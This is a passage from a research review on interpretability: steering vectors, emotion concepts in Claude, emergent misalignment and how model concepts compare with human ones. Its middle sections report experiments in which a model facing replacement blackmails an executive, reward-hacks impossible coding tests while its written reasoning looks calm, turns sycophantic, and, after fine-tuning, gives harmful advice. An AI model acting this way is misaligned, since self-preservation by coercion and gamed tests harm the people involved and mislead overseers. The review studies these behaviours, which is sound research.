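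This defence fits the result on names well, because the match with a random network failed on new names. It is less effective against parasites, which can work on new inputs. In one experiment by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, a map used a review's topic, food or entertainment, to control whether Llama called the review positive or negative. The map still worked on nouns and adjectives absent from its training data, and made the target label about 37 times more likely relative to the other label.

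### What makes a match informative

A high interchange intervention accuracy is therefore only a starting point, and its value depends on the controls:

- **Restricted maps.** A rotation has fewer ways to add information of its own. The restriction is also less severe than it sounds, because a rotation can give a variable several dimensions. It can swap the position on a circle of weekdays, for example, by swapping the plane that contains the circle.
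- **Held-out inputs.** New sentences are not enough if they contain familiar names. The test inputs should differ in whatever the map could have memorised.
- **Random networks.** Researchers can run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights, as in the dead salmon argument about probes. Even rotations sometimes score above chance on such copies, so the score on the trained network matters less than the difference between the two.

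A parasite could pass all three, since it can work on new inputs and may use directions that exist only because of training. To detect it, researchers can use the same kind of map to test an absurd algorithm, such as the one where the carry adds 7. They can also remove the supposed variable and see whether the model still does the task.

These controls still require someone to propose an algorithm first. Sun and Toneva (2026) avoid this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* by testing only whether two networks use the same algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task. If the two networks share an algorithm, each network's activations should be about as similar to the other's as to those of its own variants.

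They first tried this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers followed six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. For indirect object identification, the scores were high within the GPT-2 and Pythia families (0.73 and 0.92) and low between them (0.13), which agrees with earlier findings that the two families solve the task differently. The method measures similarity with linear transformations, so it could miss an algorithm that two networks share but encode in ways no linear transformation can relate.

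## Steering: changing behaviour through one concept

Causal abstraction needs a proposed algorithm, and nobody has one for much of what language models do, such as flattering a user or cheating on a programming task. Researchers can still use steering to test whether a single concept affects such behaviour. They add a vector for the concept to the model's activations during a run.

### Making and applying a steering vector

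The simplest recipe is the difference of averages that Marks and Tegmark used for truth. The vector v is the average activation on texts that involve the concept minus the average on texts that don't. Whatever the two sets of texts have in common, such as their topics or length, largely cancels out. While the model processes a new prompt, the researchers replace each activation h with

h + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. The direction of an SAE feature can replace v, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Researchers often state the strength as a fraction of a typical activation's length. If that length is 200, a strength of 0.05 means adding a vector of length 10.

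A vector computed from short stories might represent a literary style if adding it changes only how a model writes stories. If it also changes how the model writes code, the later layers must respond to the same direction in both settings. Effects on text unlike the source texts are therefore evidence that the model uses the same representation in different settings. This evidence is weaker if the vector is added at an unnaturally high strength, or if the two sets of texts used to compute it differed in more than the concept.

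### 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied this method to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. Each story had a character who feels that emotion. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged each emotion's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. An emotion's vector is its average minus the average over all the emotions. To reduce the influence of unrelated properties, they also removed the directions that explain half of the variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral transcripts.

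To keep a vector made this way from simply detecting emotional vocabulary, the instructions for the stories banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. In a stricter check, a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changed. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, activation just before the model's reply increased along the "afraid" vector and decreased along the "calm" vector. A similar comparison of 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams showed a clear difference only in later layers, after the model had combined the number with its context.

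The ban on emotion words is a weak control. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used 709 stories about 12 emotions that a different model had written under the same instructions, and represented each story by the average of its words' static vectors, which ignore context and word order. Directions built from these averages identified the right emotion for 41 to 51 per cent of new stories, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife contains many words that often occur near "desperate". Averaged word vectors can't explain the results of the dose test or the effects of steering, so the case for general emotion concepts rests mainly on those.

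### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

For the first steering experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people. They had the model choose between each pair, in both orders, and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model at a strength of 0.5, which is very large. Adding "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, a vector's correlation with the ratings predicted how steering with it would change them (r = 0.85).

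Much smaller pushes affected unwanted behaviour. In one test, the model acts as an email assistant that is about to be replaced, and discovers that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. The rates at a strength of 0.05 were:

| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

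The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released one recognises the test too often to blackmail anyone in it.

They also gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Models can respond to such tasks with reward hacking, which means passing the tests without doing the intended task. One task was to write a function that adds up any list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model could pass by checking a few entries and applying a formula that works only for evenly spaced numbers. Across the seven tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5 per cent with "desperate" at a steering strength of −0.1 to about 70 per cent at +0.1. The model's written reasoning could look entirely calm even when it was steered towards desperation, so a person reading it would have missed the cause.

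Some effects of steering were less orderly. Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but adding more reduced it, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsh.

Equal pushes along "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects, so general disruption can't explain the results. A simple difference between good and bad moods can't explain them either, because both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail. The meaning of the "desperate" vector is less certain. Stories about desperate people probably often show them breaking rules, so part of the vector may represent drastic action under pressure rather than the emotion.

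The vectors also generalise across characters. They follow whichever emotion is most relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or Claude. Unlike a human mood, they don't persist through a conversation. The researchers call the resulting patterns of behaviour "functional emotions". They interpret their results as evidence that the model represents emotion concepts which influence its behaviour, not that it has subjective experiences. Anthropic writes in its summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), that "none of this tells us whether language models actually feel anything".

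### A narrow fault that spreads

Training can provide similar evidence even when researchers haven't chosen a concept in advance. If teaching a model one narrow habit also changes its behaviour in unrelated situations, the habit and the other behaviour probably share some internal cause.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of questions that had nothing to do with code. For instance, it recommended a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With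 GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In a control experiment, the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to use in teaching. Training on the same answers then didn't produce comparable misalignment, so the model in the original experiment seems to have generalised from the intent the answers implied rather than from the code itself.

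The headline rate comes from eight selected questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the original study found a rate of only 6 per cent on a wider set of 48. In Nadaf's own experiments with Qwen 2.5 14B, the control failed, because models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers in 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for those trained on insecure code.

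### The toxic persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the shared cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned the model on sets of bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and each set made it broadly misaligned. They then used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning. From the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, they selected ten by steering. Steering a feature had to cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned ones, while making no more than 10 per cent of the answers incoherent.

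The strongest feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's safety rules by having it play a role. Its rise in activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. Its activity also rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, even though the model's answers still showed no misalignment.

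Their proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so training strengthens that character along with its other habits. The ten features have different effects. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm did increase factual errors.

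Features that became less active also matter. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, describes one that is most active at the start of the assistant's turn. Restoring it reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1 per cent in every misaligned model. Subtracting many of the other realigning features from the original model caused hardly any misalignment, so losing them seems to remove a protection against misalignment rather than cause it directly.

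### What the 2026 studies change

The OpenAI result holds up in other models, with qualifications. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Adding a single feature to Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers in 62 per cent of cases, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. But only 20 per cent of the features they had picked as promising caused any misalignment. Random features, which they tested in three of the models, had almost no effect; their highest rates of misaligned answers averaged 0.2 per cent or less.

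Nadaf tested whether the persona exists before fine-tuning. He gave the original Qwen model the same responses twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflects the supposed speaker. Nadaf extracted a few directions from these differences for each of four subjects and found that they overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow habit, so it may have prevented the model from learning anything from the fine-tuning. Stronger evidence comes from adding the directions to the original model, which made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers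 misaligned.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge this most directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, where they argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They tested 12 combinations of models and datasets on 822 prompts and measured how far each prompt's activation in the original model was from that of the average training prompt. The further away it was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This figure overstates the correlation for single prompts because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer for each model.

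Li and colleagues also rewrote training data from advice into code, or the reverse, without changing the content. Misalignment fell by about half on average. Directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77 in Olmo 3.1 32B), but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Models simply told to play an evil character showed no decline with distance. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning doesn't switch the whole model to an evil persona.

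This evidence rules out a switch that works equally on all prompts. Persona features could still contribute to the effect, because fine-tuning could activate them more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data. Betley and colleagues had already found more misalignment when answers had to look like code.

*Position* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic preferences led to misaligned content in 5.9 per cent of coherent answers, so malicious examples aren't necessary to cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues had restored a misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery in its own experiments, but attributes it largely to differences in response length.

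### When steering fails

The most striking steering results come from concepts and strengths that worked. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's earlier demonstrations with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They succeeded in basic cases, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, strength and context, and features with similar themes were difficult to tell apart. The inputs that activate a feature also do not reliably predict its effect on the output. Vetter and colleagues found that the features fine-tuning had strengthened most were no more effective for steering than the others.

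Strong steering also damages fluency. A model that repeats one word may score highly for the concept and be useless, so the persona studies cap the share of incoherent answers. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) includes fluency in its scoring of steering methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model rated each steered answer for whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, and a zero on any of the three made the total zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models better than every method that changes activations, and fine-tuning came second. For detecting concepts, a simple difference of averages was among the best methods. SAE features were not competitive at either task.

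This is fairly strong evidence against steering as a tool, but it is weaker evidence on whether models have general concepts. A prompt can draw on everything the model does with an instruction, while steering adds the same vector at every position. Steering is still better for testing whether one particular direction has an effect.

### Is the more abstract representation the weaker cause?

Two earlier results suggest a trade-off between generality and causal strength. Concept vectors, which stay similar across question formats, could rarely make a model perform a task that the prompt didn't already contain. The general truth direction slightly lowered the probability of correct answers, while narrower directions raised it. Emotion vectors and persona features, by contrast, are broad and have large effects. But the studies differ in more than how abstract the representation is:

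| Representation | How researchers chose it | Effect they measured | Comparison with a narrower one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vector | Similarity across formats | Probability of particular tokens | Function vectors |
| General truth direction | Probe trained on all domains | Probability of the correct answer | Directions for single domains |
| Emotion vector | Average over stories | Choices, blackmail, cheating | None |
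| Persona feature | Largest effect when steered | Share of misaligned answers | None |

The contrast is partly due to how the features and components were selected. Wang and colleagues kept ten features out of 1,000 because they had strong effects, so their strength isn't evidence about abstract features in general. Opiełka and colleagues chose the components of concept vectors for their invariance, regardless of effect. Emotion vectors are the better counterexample, because the method for constructing them doesn't take into account their effect on the output.

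The measured effects also differ in how specific the output must be. To answer "sweet" after "salty", a model needs the relation, the word, the language and the format, and an abstract vector supplies only the relation. Many different emails would count as blackmail, so a push towards desperation only has to change the model's decision, and the rest of the model can supply the details. An abstract representation may therefore be better at shifting a tendency than at producing one exact answer, but none of these studies tested this explanation directly.

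Researchers have also measured generality in different ways. By the standard that Opiełka and colleagues applied to function vectors, misalignment directions look less abstract than the word "persona" suggests. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the direction derived from bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the direction derived from the same advice rewritten as code. Emotion vectors look more general, since those derived from stories resemble those derived from a speaker's own turns in a dialogue. However, the direction for the same emotion in the other speaker is almost perpendicular.

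So abstract representations are not always weak causes of behaviour. We don't yet know whether they affect the same behaviour less than narrow ones do, because only the studies of relations and truth compared the two. For emotions, researchers could make a second "desperate" vector using only failed programming sessions, then compare it at equal strength with the vector made from stories. If the narrow vector increased cheating more but had little effect on blackmail, the trade-off would hold for emotions too.

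## Comparing model concepts with human concepts

A model's concept can apply across many surface forms and still differ from the human one. The "desperate" vector would be an example if part of it represents drastic action. Similarly, a child who calls a whale a fish has a general concept of fish, which covers salmon, sharks and drawings of both, but it includes an animal that a biologist would exclude. Such differences could matter when a model follows instructions, because its concept of "fair" or "dangerous" might cover cases that the user's does not.

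Researchers compare model concepts with human concepts mostly by using methods from psychology. They ask people and models to judge which things are alike, list properties of a word, or rate words on given scales. These methods need only a model's answers, so they also work for models whose activations are not public. With open models, researchers can also search for internal features whose activity follows the human ratings.

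### The odd one out

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used a similarity test in which the task is to pick which of three objects is least like the other two. The study's 1,854 everyday objects can form about 1.06 billion such triplets, and an earlier project had collected human choices for 4.7 million of them. Du and colleagues gave the same triplets to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as photographs and to ChatGPT-3.5 as names with short definitions.

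They then looked for the properties behind the choices. Their method gives each object a list x of numbers, none negative and most of them zero, and adjusts the lists until they predict the choices. The probability that objects i and j go together, so that k is the odd one out, is

e^(xᵢ · xⱼ) / (e^(xᵢ · xⱼ) + e^(xᵢ · xₖ) + e^(xⱼ · xₖ))

Suppose the only two dimensions are "food" and "red". A strawberry is (1, 1), a banana (1, 0) and a fire engine (0, 1). The banana and the fire engine each have a 42 per cent chance of being the odd one out. Deleting "red" raises the fire engine's chance to 58 per cent, so a missing dimension affects the choices.

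Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions each for people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini. Many of the models' dimensions matched human ones, including those for animals, food and vehicles. For ChatGPT-3.5, 31 dimensions correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, and for Gemini, 42 did. The models divided some categories more finely than people did, for example into wild animals and livestock. People also had dimensions for red, white and black, which both models lacked. This is unsurprising for ChatGPT-3.5, which was given definitions instead of photographs, but Gemini was given the photographs and still lacked these dimensions.

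A model can learn a lot about how people group things from text alone. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that representations from models trained only to predict text can predict people's judgements and resemble patterns of brain activity.

A model's choices are an imperfect guide to its activations. Du and colleagues tested an open model, Qwen2-VL 7B, on 48 objects. The similarities implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.70 with human similarities, but the distances between its image activations had a correlation of only 0.42. These activations came from the part of the model that processes images, so later parts may have brought its choices closer to human choices.

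### Robins, penguins and compression

People see some members of a category as more typical than others. For example, most consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models represent categories this way too. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments and examined the internal vectors of more than 40 models with up to 72 billion weights.

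Researchers sorted each model's vectors into clusters with k-means, a method that keeps every vector close to the average of its cluster. In the best layers, the clusters agreed with the human categories at about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT-large, with only 340 million weights, reached 0.60, so size was not decisive. The vectors matched human ratings of typicality only weakly. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, so "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is, but for most models the correlation between closeness and rated typicality was below 0.2.

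Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between compression and detail. They score a set of categories by

L = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n + β · (average squared distance from the category's centre)

where N is the number of items, n is the size of each category and β sets the weight of the last term. The other terms give the number of bits needed to say which category an item belongs to. Eight animals in two groups of four need 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Eight groups of one need 3 bits but have no spread, while a single group needs no bits but has the most spread. A low L means a compact description that loses little.

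The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress more aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance. However, the comparison favours the models, because k-means chooses clusters that make the distance term small, and the human categories were not chosen that way. The weak match with typicality is better evidence of a difference, though it depends on a single measure, the cosine between an item and its category name. The odd-one-out test also suggests that people use more detail. It took 7 to 13 dimensions per object to predict people's choices almost as well as the full set did, compared with 3 to 8 for ChatGPT-3.5's choices.

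### Listing properties of abstract words

One theory in psychology holds that people understand abstract words such as "justice", which have no colour or shape to picture, through experiences, emotions and social situations. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested whether language models do something similar. They repeated two experiments in which people had listed properties of words, using models in place of people.

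In one experiment, Chlapanis and colleagues gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns, ten times each, and asked for four properties, situations or associations per noun, as spontaneously as possible. The example for "sympathy" was "hug, friends, joy, sun", which has one word from each of four categories: sensorimotor ("hug"), social ("friends"), internal state ("joy") and verbal association ("sun"). A language model then sorted the answers into these categories.

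| | Internal states and emotions | Verbal associations | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (estimated ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The correlation measures whether people and models give the same kinds of property for the same words. If people list emotions for "grief" and a model lists equally many for "theory", their totals match but the correlation is low. The ceiling is the correlation expected between the averages of two groups of people, not between two individuals. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.375, and combining the answers of all 21 models gave only 0.39. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Larger models did no better.

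The human participants responded to German words, while the models received English translations. This could lower the correlation, but it can't be the main cause of the gap between models and humans, because the second experiment used English instructions and gave almost the same result (0.37 at best, with a ceiling of 0.92). That experiment also included concrete words, for which the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53. Chlapanis and colleagues see the gap as specific to abstract concepts, but the scores for concrete words are also far below the ceiling, so the difference between the two kinds of words seems to be a matter of degree.

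Other instructions didn't make the models' answers match people's. The best score among GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose to 0.35 when they were asked for up to 12 properties, and to 0.34 when they were asked to answer as an ordinary person would. Asking them to recall personal experiences made all three models' answers less like people's.

### Why ratings look more human

Chlapanis and colleagues also had the models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they relate a word to emotion, colour or morality. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models did better. On 93 words that occurred in both tasks, the models averaged 78 per cent of the human ceiling for ratings and 32 per cent for lists, so the choice of words doesn't explain the difference.

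Rating a word on a given dimension only requires the model to judge how far that dimension applies, whereas listing properties requires it to choose what to mention. Training to predict text probably favours words that often occur near the given word. A model that lists "court, law, judge, scales" for "justice" may still represent the link between injustice and anger. The low correlations are therefore good evidence that models don't draw on emotions as people do when they answer freely, but weak evidence that their concepts lack emotional content.

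Training a model to be a chat assistant contributes to the gap. With identical prompts containing three examples, Qwen3 8B's score fell from 0.45 before this training to 0.36 after it, and Gemma 3 4B's fell from 0.41 to 0.37. The limit of 0.38 therefore applies to chat models given the original instructions. The examples can shift the answers of models without chat training, so these scores are only approximate.

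Models' ratings also differ from people's on some features. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared the two on about 4,400 words and found that models did not match people on features tied to the senses and movement. In the newer study, large models agreed well with people about the senses, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings for movement had a correlation of only 0.12 with human ratings.

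Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the same dimensions inside Gemma 3 4B and 12B. For most scales, they found a feature whose activity correlated with the human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Space, quantity and time were the main exceptions. They picked the best of many candidate features, which inflates the correlations, but chance alone is unlikely to produce values this high across 751 words. In the 4B model, a feature active on edible things correlated at 0.58 with human ratings on a sensory scale. The model's own sensory ratings had an average correlation of −0.09 with the human ones, so asking a model for ratings can also underestimate what it represents.

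Strengthening a feature for social content in the 4B model raised the share of social properties in its lists by 14.7 percentage points. For a feature related to internal states, the increase was 9.4 points. These features can affect the lists, but the experiment doesn't show how much they contribute when nobody strengthens them. Some of the features also respond to words outside their supposed category.

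### Following the rules of an invented language

A model's concepts can differ from human ones and still be more than word statistics. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have only word statistics, using invented languages whose correct sentences look very unlikely by the standards of ordinary text. They described the rules in English and gave no examples of correct output. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3 32B with and without written reasoning, OLMo 2 32B, and Llama 3 70B without chat training. Each model answered each task 50 times.

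In the first group of tasks, the models wrote stories. One prompt asked for an ordinary English story, and another did the same but also contained a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. A third presented these pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely repeat what they have just read, both prompts with the list should have similar effects. After the researchers had removed surrounding explanations, the median share of rare pairs in the output was:

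| Prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3, with reasoning | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English story | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| English story, pairs listed | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Story in the new language | 57% | 63% | 71% |

Llama's stories in the new language were not reliably different from its English stories with the list.

The second group of tasks required an irrelevant extra verb after each main verb, marked with "-qw". When the instructions also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning, the verbs in each pair became less similar in all the models, even though neighbouring verbs in text tend to be related.

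The translation tasks are the most demanding, with about 15 rules in one and 17 in the other. In the easier one, "-qw" marks the past in the first language but the future in the second, which uses "-jx" for the past. Copying an ending therefore changes the tense. All the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did. The harder task required an answer in digits and punctuation that didn't appear in the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes produced a perfect translation.

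Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models use patterns more abstract than how often symbols occur together. The translations are the best evidence for this, because a correct answer preserves tense, possession and family relationships but replaces the symbols that express them. Memorisation is unlikely, since a search of eight large collections of training text found only one of the 19 test phrases, and only in unrelated contexts. The story task is weaker evidence, because when the prompt includes an instruction to use the listed pairs, a model could succeed by copying them.

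A behavioural test like this can rule out explanations that don't fit the model's answers, but it can't distinguish between several that do. Qwen3 might represent each rule as a variable, or it might work through the rules one at a time in its written reasoning. Zimmerman and colleagues point out that failure is ambiguous too, because a model may represent a rule but be unable to produce the unfamiliar output. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell such possibilities apart, as they did with the Clock and Pizza networks.

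### The right answer by an unintended rule

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced puzzles that test 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. People did far better than the machines of the time, and Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, still found a large gap between people and GPT-4. Asking a model to state the rule it used gives a little more information than its answer alone.

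Beger, Yi and colleagues gave the 480 puzzles to three newer models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). The models had to state the rule as well as produce the grid. In the text version, numbers stood for the colours. People, who saw images, got 73 per cent right.

| Model (medium reasoning effort) | Text | Images | Images, with Python |
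|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

Beger and colleagues then judged whether each rule fitted the examples and whether it used the intended concept. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers and, if there were several, take the second smallest. This fitted all the examples and gave the right grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size and then by colour number, and remove the first two. This also fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid in the test.

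Such rules are general in that they apply to any grid, but few people would think of them. With text, the models used the intended concepts considerably less often than people did, so accuracy overestimated their grasp of those concepts. With images, accuracy underestimated their grasp, because the models often stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid. The text format may have encouraged odd rules, since it is natural to sort numbers but not colours.

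In over 90 per cent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the model's output grid followed from the rule it stated. This makes the rules informative but doesn't prove that the models used them. Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding numbers by the method taught in school, which fit its answer, but it had computed that answer in a different way. Agreement is more convincing when an unusual rule predicts a particular mistake and the model makes it.

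Models have since improved. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, each with ten test grids. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the grids right, while the older Qwen3-32B got 10.5 per cent. But no model got all ten grids right in more than 24 per cent of the puzzles. If a model got either all or none of the grids right in each puzzle, its share of fully solved puzzles would equal its overall accuracy. The models therefore often seem to find rules that work on only some grids, or to make mistakes in applying them.

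Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' activations and found that puzzles clustered by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them, rather than by the benchmark's concepts. Two puzzles about moving objects could lie close together even if one concerned "inside and outside" and the other "above and below". These categories are general, but they differ from the ones the designers had in mind. It is less clear whether they differ from other people's. A person who had to choose among the 16 concept names picked the intended one for 97 per cent of the puzzles, but the question supplied the categories, much as in a rating task. Nobody asked people to sort the puzzles freely, and they might have grouped them the same way the models did.
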